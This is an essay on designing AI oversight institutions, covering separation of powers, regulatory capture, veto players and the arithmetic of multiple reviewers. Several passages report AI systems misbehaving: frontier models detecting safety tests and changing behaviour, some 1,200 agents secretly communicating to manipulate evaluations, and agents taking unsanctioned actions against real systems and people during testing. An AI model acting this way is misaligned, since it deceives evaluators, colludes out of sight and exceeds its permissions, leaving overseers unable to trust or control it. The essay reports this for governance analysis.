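# Institutional design for AI oversight: strong public authority and independent checks on it

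## What AI oversight bodies do and why their power needs checking

An AI oversight body, or overseer, is a public institution that examines companies developing artificial intelligence, or the systems they build, and can report its findings, order changes or impose penalties. Some overseers are regulators with statutory powers, while others are testing institutes that can only advise. They usually examine frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which only a few firms build. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball defines governing as setting rules for how people should use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, settling disputes about them and holding rule-breakers to account.

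An AI oversight body has power over AI firms, and through them over everyone who uses their products. Its design therefore also involves its checks, meaning the judges, legislators, journalists, researchers and foreign governments who can expose, delay, correct or reverse what it does. The central problem in designing AI oversight is how much power to give the body and how much to give its checks.

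### One model, six functions

An overseer has six functions, in roughly this order: setting standards, getting access, testing, deciding, enforcing, and investigating afterwards. Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at chemistry and wants to sell it.

Months earlier, the overseer set a standard that no company may sell a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a nerve agent. Its staff now ask for access to the model and the company's own test records. They also ask for a version with the safety filters switched off, because someone may later find a way round the filters. To test the model, the overseer's chemists set planning exercises to two groups of volunteers, one with the model and one with only a search engine. The group with the model gets noticeably further. The overseer could refuse permission, but it decides to allow the sale on condition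 that the company blocks a class of chemistry questions and runs a monitor to spot people trying to evade the block. In the third month, an inspector discovers that the company has switched the monitor off for business customers. The overseer enforces the condition by fining the company and ordering it to switch the monitor back on. A year later, police arrest a man who used the model to plan a poisoning. The overseer investigates how he got past the block, publishes its findings and rewrites the standard.

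In real cases, the company may hand over a weaker version than the one it means to sell, which makes the chemists' result worthless, however careful they were. Ball points out that developers update a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) almost weekly, so permission given in March may cover a somewhat different product by June. He would therefore apply the rules to the firm rather than to each model. The decision may also come after release, as with the withdrawal of two models in June 2026. A halt order (a government order to stop developing, releasing or offering a model) then affects customers as well as the company.

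Few real bodies perform all six functions. In the United States, for instance, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is largely responsible for testing.

### Too weak to act

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that few of these oversight institutions and powers exist in jurisdictions that have a serious stake in AI but do not lead it. Of the 144 governance actors surveyed, four in five existed before they took on AI, and nine are dedicated AI regulators. Only six provisions are in binding law, and two of those set up an evaluation institution without requiring any evaluations. The people who can test models and the people who can issue orders mostly work in different institutions.

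The survey treats much of this as a deliberate choice rather than a shortfall, since these governments tend to regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying models. That seems fair for a country with no frontier developer of its own. It is less reassuring when the danger comes from what the model can do for anyone who asks, as in the nerve agent case.

Legal power does little good if the office that holds it cannot pay for staff and computers. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Those controls date from October 2022 and have often had bipartisan support in Congress. Yet when Ball wrote in April 2025, the bureau had outdated information systems and faced a possible budget cut. He concludes that Congress might starve even a well-designed AI regulator of funds. This is only one agency, and Ball concedes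 that the American and British AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired able people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes another difficulty that money only partly solves. AI systems change fast, and examining them takes deep specialist knowledge and sustained access to details that companies keep private.

### Strong enough to misuse

Each of the six functions can be used corruptly. An overseer can write a standard that a friendly company already meets and its rival does not. It can demand internal documents month after month from a company that criticises it, or leave that company's model at the back of the testing queue. It can fine one firm for what it overlooks in another, and it can close an investigation that leads towards an ally. Each of these acts looks like ordinary administration, so the corruption is hard to prove.

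*AI policy must fail gracefully* (2026), an Asterisk essay on how AI policy might survive a government that acts in bad faith, accuses the US Department of Defense of retaliating against the AI developer Anthropic, including by trying to designate it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The department held that a supplier should not restrict lawful military uses of what the military buys. It was acting as a customer, so the dispute is not a failure of safety oversight. But the same designation would be proper against a supplier that a foreign power had compromised, and outsiders can tell proper use from punishment only if the government has to give its reasons to somebody who can question them.

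An overseer may also come to serve the industry or faction it is meant to control, which is regulatory capture in the narrow sense. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó uses the term more broadly, for any process through which special interests affect state intervention. Nearly every regulator is a little captured by that definition, so the narrow sense is more useful here. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology moves fast, the companies know far more than the regulator, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Large firms can offer their internal practices as "best practices", knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to follow them.

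Ball agrees that capture often happens without corruption, because officials who deal with better-informed firms every day find it hard not to defer to them. He worries less than most about technology companies seeking rules to keep rivals out, which he thinks they have seldom done. He worries more about schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, which all stand to lose business to AI. A single powerful regulator gives them one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review whatever an AI produces in that profession's field. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, because the conflicts are political.

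Fear of misuse also weakens overseers. Ball notes that firms will share sensitive information only if they trust that an aggressive regulator, or some neighbouring agency, will not use it against them. If he is right, some limits on what an overseer may do with a company's secrets would give the overseer better access to information.

### Dividing power, and the case for one person in charge

Concern about the abuse of public power is much older than AI. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French jurist Montesquieu observed that anyone with power tends to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. He proposed arranging government so that power checks power. He distinguished the powers to make laws, to carry them out and to judge crimes and disputes, and he thought liberty impossible if one person or body held them together. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can make tyrannical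 ones and execute them tyrannically, and someone who both makes laws and judges cases has arbitrary control over other people's lives.

The overseer in the nerve agent story does all three on a small scale. It writes the rule, sends the inspector, and decides whether the company broke the rule. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading countries' AI laws, gives its highest grade only to this kind of authority, with independent rule-making, broad investigative powers, direct enforcement and statutory independence. There are good reasons to want such a body, chiefly speed and expertise. But Montesquieu's separation of powers does not exist inside it, so the checks have to come from outside.

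In *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays urging Americans to ratify the US Constitution, Madison argued that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be made to control itself. He considered elections the main control on government, but experience had shown that they were not enough. He therefore wanted each branch to have both the legal means and the personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He also valued having state and national governments that could restrain each other. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies this approach to AI, treating some advanced systems as a fourth holder of power alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks among all four.

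Madison doubted that giving the executive an absolute veto over legislation would work. He thought the executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The power to halt an AI model outright has the same weakness. An official may not dare to use it against a popular product, but may use it for a bad reason in a crisis.

In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Alexander Hamilton, Madison's co-author, argued for concentrating executive power. He thought a feeble executive meant bad government, whatever the theory behind it, and that an energetic one needed unity (one person in charge), a reasonable term of office, adequate funds and sufficient powers. One person can decide and act quickly, while a committee quarrels. He also argued that a single officer is easier to watch, because committees hide blame. In New York the governor shared the power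 of appointment with a council. When scandalous appointments came to light, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public never learned who was responsible.

Hamilton supported checks on the executive, who he thought should depend on the people and answer to them. He also favored a large, slow legislature because he thought haste in making laws did more harm than good. His design gives deliberation to many people and execution to one. For AI oversight, that would suggest having one named official sign a halt order and leaving others free to examine it afterwards. But Hamilton also lists secrecy among the advantages of a single executive, and the public cannot closely watch an official whose reasons are secret. An AI overseer will want to keep much of what it learns confidential, including information about weapons and company secrets.

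### Two kinds of strength

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, which depends on its staff, knowledge, money, access and legal power. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state strength. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and put its decisions into effect. A Chinese emperor could have any subject killed but had trouble reaching most of them. A modern democracy can tax almost everyone's income at source but cannot lawfully kill its critics. Mann combined high and low levels of each power to define four types of state.

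| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low despotic power | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | Imperial (ancient Rome, Egypt) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

The distinction applies fairly well to overseers. A government that can ban a model by decree but employs nobody able to test one is in the imperial box. Even if it means well, its orders will be arbitrary because it does not know what it is banning. Most proposals for AI oversight in effect aim for the bureaucratic box, with good testers, real access, and no power to act without giving reasons. Mann's evidence suggests that the two kinds of strength need not rise together. He observes that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union never mobilised their societies for the Second World War as fully as Britain did, though Britain's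 government was far more constrained.

Mann thought infrastructural power could do harm. As a state becomes able to do more, it makes more binding rules and is more likely to act despotically towards individuals and weak minorities, even while it remains weak against dominant groups. Applied to AI, this means a start-up or a lone researcher has more to fear from a capable overseer than the largest companies do. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) extends the worry to wartime, when infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends.

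The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of liberty on a similar contrast in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). When the state is far more powerful than society, the result is despotism, which they call the Despotic Leviathan. When society is far more powerful than the state, nobody can protect people from one another. Liberty survives in a corridor between these extremes, and only while state and society both keep growing stronger in competition, which the book calls the Red Queen effect. A state that has a constitution and ministries but cannot enforce its authority is a Paper Leviathan, and an AI regulator with a statute and no staff would be a small version of one. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people at most intellectual work, could push a free society out of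 the corridor on either side.

The narrow corridor theory, which depends on a balance between state and society, has poor statistical support. *The Expansive Corridor* (Murphy and O'Reilly, 2023) used historical data on state capacity to test whether that balance predicted later improvement in both, and found very little evidence that it did. Defenders could blame the measurements, which are difficult to make. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) had AI models score twelve countries decade by decade. In most countries, changes in the scores for state power had almost no correlation with changes in an established expert index. That index tracks control of territory, which barely changes in settled states, so the mismatch is weak evidence about the quality of the scores. But a theory that depends on a balance between two quantities is harder to defend if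 nobody can measure them reliably. The theory is more useful as a reminder that either state or society can become too strong than as a law about how to keep them in balance.

Acemoglu told MIT News, in *The permanent struggle for liberty* (2019), that liberty comes from people organising to defend it, not from checks and balances. This is a real objection to relying on institutional design alone to get AI oversight right. Formal rules are still useful, because a right to appeal or to see documents helps people who are already willing to challenge an oversight body.

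### Independent of whom?

*Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive* (Dixit 2021), a review of *The Narrow Corridor*, argues, among other objections, that "state" and "society" are too coarse as categories. This matters a good deal for AI, where the state is at once regulator, customer, promoter and spy. People who call for an independent overseer may mean any of three things.

Independence from politicians means that a president or minister cannot dictate the decision on a particular model or dismiss the official who made it. The usual legal safeguard is for-cause removal protection, a rule that officials can be dismissed only for stated faults such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court's Slaughter case concerned how far the US Constitution allows this protection. Independence from industry depends on who pays the overseer, where its staff worked before and hope to work next, and whose test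 results it relies on. People mention independence from the security services least. Intelligence agencies hold much of the secret knowledge needed to judge whether a model would help with a weapon, but they may also want to use the model themselves and prefer to keep a dangerous capability secret.

An oversight body can be independent in one respect but not in others. A commission whose members serve fixed terms may be protected from the president but still depend on AI companies' own tests. A laboratory inside a ministry, with public money and its own scientists, may be independent of industry, but the minister can suppress its report. A body legally protected from both government and industry may still have to accept an intelligence agency's word about a biological risk because its staff are not cleared to see the evidence.

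The law also does not settle how freely a body decides in practice, so scholars distinguish formal independence from actual independence. Madison wrote that if judges depended on the legislature for their pay, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". Depending on others for knowledge can limit independence in the same way. In the twenty jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, every independent monitor named in the rules is a court, a police force, a certification body or some other institution that existed for another purpose, never an AI institute. Such a monitor may have no obligations to AI companies but still have to ask them what their models can do.

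## When dividing authority helps and when it harms

Requiring several bodies to agree on a decision prevents some mistakes and causes others. Suppose three reviewers examine every frontier model before it goes on sale. Each misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly rejects a safe one 10% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, meaning that one reviewer's error makes another's no more likely. (The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.)

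Suppose three reviewers judge each model independently, and each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. If any one reviewer can block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But a safe model is released only when all three approve it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so the reviewers wrongly block the other 27.1%. If blocking requires a majority, they miss 10.4% of dangerous models and wrongly block 2.8% of safe ones. If blocking requires unanimity, they miss 48.8% of dangerous models and wrongly block 0.1% of safe ones.

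Majority rule makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, whereas the other two rules reduce one kind by increasing the other. Majority rule isn't always the right choice, because one kind of mistake can do more harm than the other. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. Under majority rule, the reviewers let through about five dangerous models and block 27 safe ones. If any one reviewer can block a model, they let through fewer than one dangerous model on average and block 257 safe ones. The stricter rule wrongly blocks about 48 more safe models for each extra dangerous model it stops. That may be a good trade when the danger is a nerve agent and a very poor one when it is bad tax advice.

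### Mistakes with a common cause

The reviewers may also depend on the same thing and fail together, which is common-cause failure. Suppose that in a quarter of cases all three base their verdict on one shared judgement, such as the company's own test report, and that this judgement is wrong as often as a lone reviewer would be. Write *m* for the chance that one reviewer misses a dangerous model, *n* for the number of reviewers and *c* for the share of cases that turn on the shared judgement. If any one reviewer can block, the chance of a miss is

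*c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × *m*ⁿ

Here that comes to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.008, or 5.6%, seven times the earlier figure.

| Who can block a release | Dangerous models missed, independent reviewers | Safe models blocked, independent reviewers | Dangerous models missed, a quarter of cases shared | Safe models blocked, a quarter of cases shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single reviewer | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
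| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 5.6% | 22.8% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 4.6% |
| All three together | 48.8% | 0.1% | 41.6% | 2.6% |

Extra reviewers shrink only the second term of the formula. Ten reviewers would still miss just over 5% of dangerous models. Keeping the original three but cutting the shared quarter to an eighth lowers the miss rate to 3.2%. So once there are a few reviewers, making them less alike is better than adding more.

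A quarter may be optimistic for AI. Adding reviewers does not help if the company submits a weakened model. Reviewers may also run the same public benchmarks or consult the same few specialists.

### The same arithmetic for an abusive order

Suppose an official wants to halt a model because its maker criticised a minister, and the order needs the consent of an agency head, a judge and a legislative committee. Each wrongly approves an abusive order 20% of the time and wrongly refuses a justified one 10% of the time. If they err independently, an abusive order gets through 0.8% of the time and a justified one fails 27.1% of the time. If in a quarter of cases all three rely on the same secret briefing and so reach the same decision, abusive orders get through 5.6% of the time.

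Giving every body a veto over releases is the best protection against a dangerous model, but it also lets any one corrupt official keep a safe model off the market. Giving every body a veto over halt orders protects companies from that official, but it leaves a dangerous model on sale whenever one body hesitates. A designer has to decide what happens when the bodies disagree, and can set different rules for first releases and withdrawals.

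Some checks also work after the decision. The economists Gratton and Morelli distinguish checks before a political decision from legal scrutiny after officials make it and voters' judgement after it takes effect. A court that can reverse an order next month does not delay it today, so later review can catch some abusive orders without blocking justified ones. However, a company wrongly ordered to stop selling a product would still lose a month's sales before the court reversed the order.

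A bigger problem with the arithmetic is that it treats officials' errors as random. An official with a grudge will wait for a friendly judge, and a company will work hardest on the reviewer it has the best chance of winning over. The formal models that follow account for the participants' motives.

### Two selfish bodies that keep each other honest

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) argue in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* that checks and balances work by giving the executive and the legislature conflicting interests while requiring both to agree on policy. In *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, Forteza and Pereyra (2017) use a simplified version of their model that can be solved in a few lines.

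Rents are whatever officials take for themselves at public expense, such as money or jobs for friends. The executive first chooses the total rents *r*, anywhere from zero to a maximum *R*. The legislature then divides *r* between itself and the executive. Each body likes its own rents and dislikes the other's. The legislature would keep all of *r* for itself, and the executive foresees this, so it sets *r* to zero rather than enrich its rival. Without the legislature, the executive would take *R*.

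The public loses nothing to corruption here, even though neither body is honest. But the result depends on how the rules connect the two bodies. In *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, a companion paper by the same three economists, separation can hurt the public through a common-pool problem, in which each body draws on the same public resource and ignores most of the cost. The rules for appointing officials must also keep the two bodies from colluding. A common-pool problem could arise in AI oversight if five agencies could each demand documents and test time from a company without consulting the others, since each would ignore how much of the engineers' time its demands used up.

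Forteza and Pereyra then ask why voters sometimes vote to abolish checks. They add a possible reform that the legislature always opposes, so keeping the checks means no reform. Voters lose 1 if the policy is wrong for the circumstances and *c* for each unit of rents (this *c* is unrelated to the shared cases above). Voters believe the country needs the reform with probability *p*. Their expected loss is *p* if they keep the checks. If they abolish them, it is 1 − *p* from the chance that the reform is a mistake, plus *cR* from corruption. So voters abolish the checks when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *cR*. If *cR* is 0.5, they do so once they are more than 75% sure that the reform is necessary.

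An executive who wants rents badly enough will always claim that reform is urgent. Voters then learn nothing from the claim and fall back on their prior opinion, which may be enough for them to loosen checks on the executive. Forteza and Pereyra point to several Latin American presidents who won popular votes for stronger executive powers, including Hugo Chávez in Venezuela in 1999, with 72%. An earlier explanation is that voters loosen checks because a ruler free to take rents is more expensive for rich elites to bribe. Forteza and Pereyra reply that this cannot easily explain the 1990s, when voters loosened checks for pro-market reforms that the elites already supported.

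This matters for AI because checks that blocked a necessary halt order during an emergency would give the next government a popular reason to remove them. The model's other assumptions fit AI less well. It assumes the two bodies are rivals, but in the United States the Commerce Department, which tests models, and the Department of Defense, which buys them, answer to the same president. When one party also controls the legislature, its committees may be reluctant to embarrass the executive. The model also assumes the legislature can see exactly how much there is to take, but an official could favour one company by putting its competitor at the back of a testing queue, and that would not appear in a budget.

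### Splitting a regulator to make it harder to corrupt

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, ask whether two regulators are harder for industry to capture than one. They assume neither regulator is benevolent, so each will hide evidence if the company makes it worthwhile. In their model, the regulators observe different things about the company, and neither knows what the other has seen.

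Suppose a company wants to hide a bad result in a chemistry test. If its cybersecurity results are clean, hiding the chemistry result is worth $10 million, because nothing else would block a sale. If they are poor, it is worth only $4 million. A single regulator who runs both tests knows which case applies and can demand a bribe of up to $10 million when the cybersecurity results are clean. A chemistry tester who cannot see those results must ask for $4 million or less to be sure the company will pay. The government can then keep that tester honest with a reward of a little over $4 million for reporting bad results, while the single regulator might need more than $10 million.

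The result depends on regulators making only offers that the company will certainly accept. A regulator willing to gamble might instead ask for $10 million and risk a refusal. The result also depends on testers not knowing each other's results, which suits AI poorly because some dangers appear only when someone combines those results. A model that is moderately capable in chemistry and good at evading monitors may be more dangerous than either score suggests. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to make the general point that giving one agency competing missions blurs its priorities but can still be better than separating them when the underlying tasks need coordination.

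De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, show that a firm may do better by offering regulators lucrative jobs later than by bribing them secretly. Everyone can see the firm hiring lenient regulators, so its promise to reward the next one is believable. Separating regulators from one another does little against an offer they can all see. In AI, job offers seem a likelier route to capture than bribes, because the companies under examination are also the obvious next employers for the people who test their models. De Chiara and Schwarz find that allowing or forbidding such moves depending on what the regulator reported is usually more efficient than a blanket ban.

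Another way to split the work is by time. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, compare one monitor who inspects a firm before an accident and investigates afterwards with two separate monitors. The firm can lower the chance of an accident by taking care, at a cost. It is too poor to pay for the damage it might cause but has hidden money for bribes. Hiriart and colleagues assume that large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide. If the difficulty grows with the square of the bribe, one bribe of 10 creates 100 units of difficulty, while two bribes of 5 create 50 in total. A single monitor can split the payments this way because it deals with the firm both before and after an accident. With separate monitors, the firm and the inspector risk a later investigator exposing both the carelessness and the bribe. Separation makes capture more expensive, so the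 government can use both monitors more often.

Hiriart and colleagues cite Canadian aviation, where the Department of Transport once set safety standards, ran airports and investigated accidents. The government eventually created a separate board to investigate accidents. They criticise the US Department of Energy for moving in the opposite direction by merging the offices that helped sites comply with safety rules with those that checked on the sites.

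Parts of this fit AI well. A frontier developer, especially a small one, could cause far more damage than it could pay for. An overseer that approved an AI model also has reasons to clear it after an accident, even without a bribe, while a separate investigator has no approval to defend. But the theoretical model assumes that everyone notices the accident. If nobody traces a poisoning to the chatbot that helped plan it, no investigation begins, so an AI overseer would need incident reports and preserved records before separating the two roles did much good.

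Splitting authority can also make corruption worse. In a 1993 model by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, several officials each control a permission that the same firm needs. Each sets a bribe without regard to the others, so total bribery is excessive. Hiriart and colleagues object that the model takes the sums at stake as fixed and leaves out what the government could do to discourage bribery. Still, the model seems a fair description of a weak state, and a reason to avoid scattering AI permits across many offices.

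### Vetoes and deadlock

In *Veto Players*, the political scientist Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as an actor whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. Suppose three bodies must all agree to change a safety standard, which is now at 2 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal levels are 3, 6 and 8, and each accepts any change that brings the standard closer to its ideal. The body whose ideal is 3 accepts only levels between 2 and 4. The other two also accept any level in that range, so the standard can rise but must stay below 4. This range is the winset, Tsebelis's term for the set of changes that every veto player would accept.

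Suppose a fourth body is added. If its ideal level is 5, the winset stays the same, because this body also accepts everything between 2 and 4. If its ideal level is 1, it accepts only levels below 2, which the others refuse, so the standard cannot change. The number of veto players therefore matters less than how far apart they are. Who makes the proposal also matters, but only within the winset. With the original three bodies, the one at 8 would propose something just under 4, and the one at 3 would propose 3.

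Tsebelis notes that Madison thought two legislative chambers less likely to conspire the more they differed. Dissimilar reviewers are also less likely to fail for the same reason. But dissimilar bodies have small winsets, meaning that few alternatives to the default outcome are acceptable to all of them. A government that chooses its checks for their independence should therefore expect more deadlock, and has to decide in advance what happens when they cannot agree. Tsebelis remarks that the default is usually, but not always, the existing policy, and an AI law can choose it. Deadlock keeps a model off the market if the law requires approval before sale, but leaves it on the market if the law lets a company sell until ordered to stop.

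Tsebelis is neutral about whether policy stability is good. It protects civil rights, for example, but it is a handicap when a shock upsets a system that was working well. His theory assumes a fixed status quo, whereas in AI the status quo keeps changing. A standard written for last year's models may hardly restrain this year's, so the rule in effect weakens if legislators cannot agree on an update. He also argues that when legislators cannot change the law, bureaucrats and judges become more independent because the legislature cannot overrule them. More vetoes in the legislature may therefore make an AI overseer more independent, which is probably the opposite of what the designers of those vetoes wanted.

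### Duplicate agencies

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau used an argument from engineering to defend duplication in government. If parts fail independently, each extra part makes the whole much less likely to fail, so duplication that looks wasteful may be worthwhile. His argument uses the same calculation as the 0.8% figure above and depends just as much on failures being independent.

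Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, adds motives to the analysis with a model in which a politician decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies have their own preferences and choose how hard to work. Duplication can help the politician when the agencies' preferences differ from hers, but it helps less if even one agency's preferences are close to hers. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each leaves the work to the others.

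Suppose each of the three reviewers, knowing that two others will look, skips the slow tests and now misses 60% of dangerous models. Even if any one of them can block a model, all three miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the dangerous ones, more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. This is a serious possibility for AI, since thorough tests take weeks of specialist work and each agency can assume that another agency, or the company, has done them. Giving each agency tests that it alone must run would reduce the temptation to skip them, but would also give up some of the duplication.

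Ting also finds that duplication can be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from an agency. The threat to do so is credible only if somebody else can do the work, and few public bodies can test a frontier model.

Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, gives a different reason to keep overlapping agencies, such as state and national regulators in a federation. She argues that assigning the same policy to several agencies of different capacity can help voters hold politicians to account, even though it looks inefficient.

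### When the overseers cannot judge the system

Two 2026 papers by Tony Rost, who directs an institute that studies the governance of superintelligence, raise a harder problem. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) starts with a central bank, which may explain its reasoning badly and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. One check can be weak while the others still work. Rost argues that this stops being true when the system under oversight is far more capable than its overseers. Understanding its reasons, questioning its conduct and deciding when to punish it all require someone who can judge its performance independently, so these checks fail together if nobody can.

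In the arithmetic above, this increases the share of cases that depend on one judgement. If that share is half, the three reviewers miss 10.4% of dangerous models even when any one of them can block. At nine-tenths, they miss 18.1%, almost as many as a single reviewer. Each reviewer's own error rate may also rise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models detect safety tests with close to 80% accuracy and adjust their behaviour, which would mislead every reviewer at once.

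The claim is a weaker prediction about regulators than it seems. Rost's first paper concerns an AI system that holds governing authority, not a product that a government regulates. He also defines the capability gap as "radical" once it degrades the checks, so the claim that checks fail when the gap is radical is partly true by definition. He does answer a related objection, that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail standards drawn from democratic theory, by showing that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. That reply does not establish how large a gap would be radical, or whether any regulator faces a gap near that size.

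His second paper comes closer to evidence. Rost rated existing AI governance arrangements on six requirements, including legitimacy, accountability and the power to correct or stop a system. Algorithmic sentencing tools in American courts were strained or failing on three of the six, the US regulator of medical devices on one, the EU's AI Act on three, the UK's AI Security Institute on four, and AI companies' voluntary commitments on all six. The ratings roughly worsen as the AI becomes more capable, but also as the institutions become weaker, and Rost says he cannot separate the two explanations with his sample. He did all the ratings himself. The medical regulator, which has the legal power to recall products, did better than the courts, whose tools were much simpler. This suggests that institutional design still matters a lot.

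Rost's most useful finding for designers is that some checks need less understanding than others. A regulator can order a system shut down without knowing how it works, so the power to stop it depends more on law than on the capability gap. Many checks on the overseer also need little technical understanding. A judge can see that an official gave no reasons, or fined one company for conduct that was ignored in another, without understanding the model. But when the official's reason is a test result, the judge needs a second opinion from someone who did not rely on the same test.

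That second opinion may increasingly come from AI as well. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that AI agents that seem separate may share underlying models, training data and errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. He writes about AI agents reviewing scientific work, but his remedies would also suit an overseer. He would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record each judgement before the reviewers see one another's.

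Separation also has to hold in practice. Törnberg describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, meant to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate the evaluations. An overseer that uses several AI reviewers would therefore have to monitor communication between them as well as check each one's work.

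## What a central overseer can do: access, testing, approval and penalties

In the previous section's calculations, reviewers already had a model to examine. A real overseer has to get access to one, find people able to test it and have the authority to act on their findings. The four arrangements below, described as of December 2026, differ most in how much they can compel.

| Overseer | How it gets access | Can it keep a model off the market? | Penalties |
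| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | Developers volunteer it, for up to 30 days | Not under the order | None under the order |
| EU AI Office | Legal duties on developers | Yes, through the European Commission, to which it belongs | Fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreements with developers | No | None |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Compulsory filing before public launch | Yes | Fines and suspension of the service |

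### Access

Access costs little money, but it requires either a law or something companies want in return. The UK institute has no statutory power to demand a model, so developers let it test their models by agreement and could stop. The United States also began with voluntary agreements. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes earlier agreements that gave the standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for public reporting of the tests.

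President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The government would also help developers choose the trusted partners, but the order contains no criteria for the choice.

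A company that takes part has little protection under the order if officials behave badly. The framework is supposed to include confidentiality requirements and limits on how the government uses the model. But under a closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company whose review dragged on for 50 days, or whose secrets leaked, would have to sue under some other law.

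The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, that narrow criteria may leave out important models, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that the collected model details and cyber-threat data would make federal systems more attractive to attackers.

### Testing

Testing is the expensive part. CAISI's appropriation was $15 million when the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) published an explainer on her draft AI legislation in June. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal salary scale allows. (Authorising money does not provide it, since Congress has to appropriate it separately.)

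If each tester costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is a guess, $15 million would pay for 50 testers for a year and leave nothing for computers. If a thorough examination takes ten people one month, those testers could examine five models at a time and would have nobody free to re-examine a model after an update.

Britain started with more money. Its government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Safety Institute in 2023. The European Commission announced in 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people, but only one of the office's five units was for AI safety.

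Executive Order 14409 came with no new money, and it gives the main technical decision to an intelligence agency. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The choice makes some sense, because the NSA already employs people who attack and defend computer systems. But the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help an untrained person make a nerve agent would fall outside the scheme if it was mediocre at hacking.

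Good methods may be harder to get than money. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), examined a blueprint for federal rules and concluded that its main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A legislature can set a deadline for a test without ensuring that the test will be good.

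Testing also needs secure facilities, because an overseer that tests dangerous models badly can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. In July 2026 the UK institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

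### Approval without a licence

Executive Order 14409 explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but access to some models has been restricted since. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) lists the events of the first eight weeks after the order. They include a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models through an export-control order, which the Congressional Research Service links to one model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

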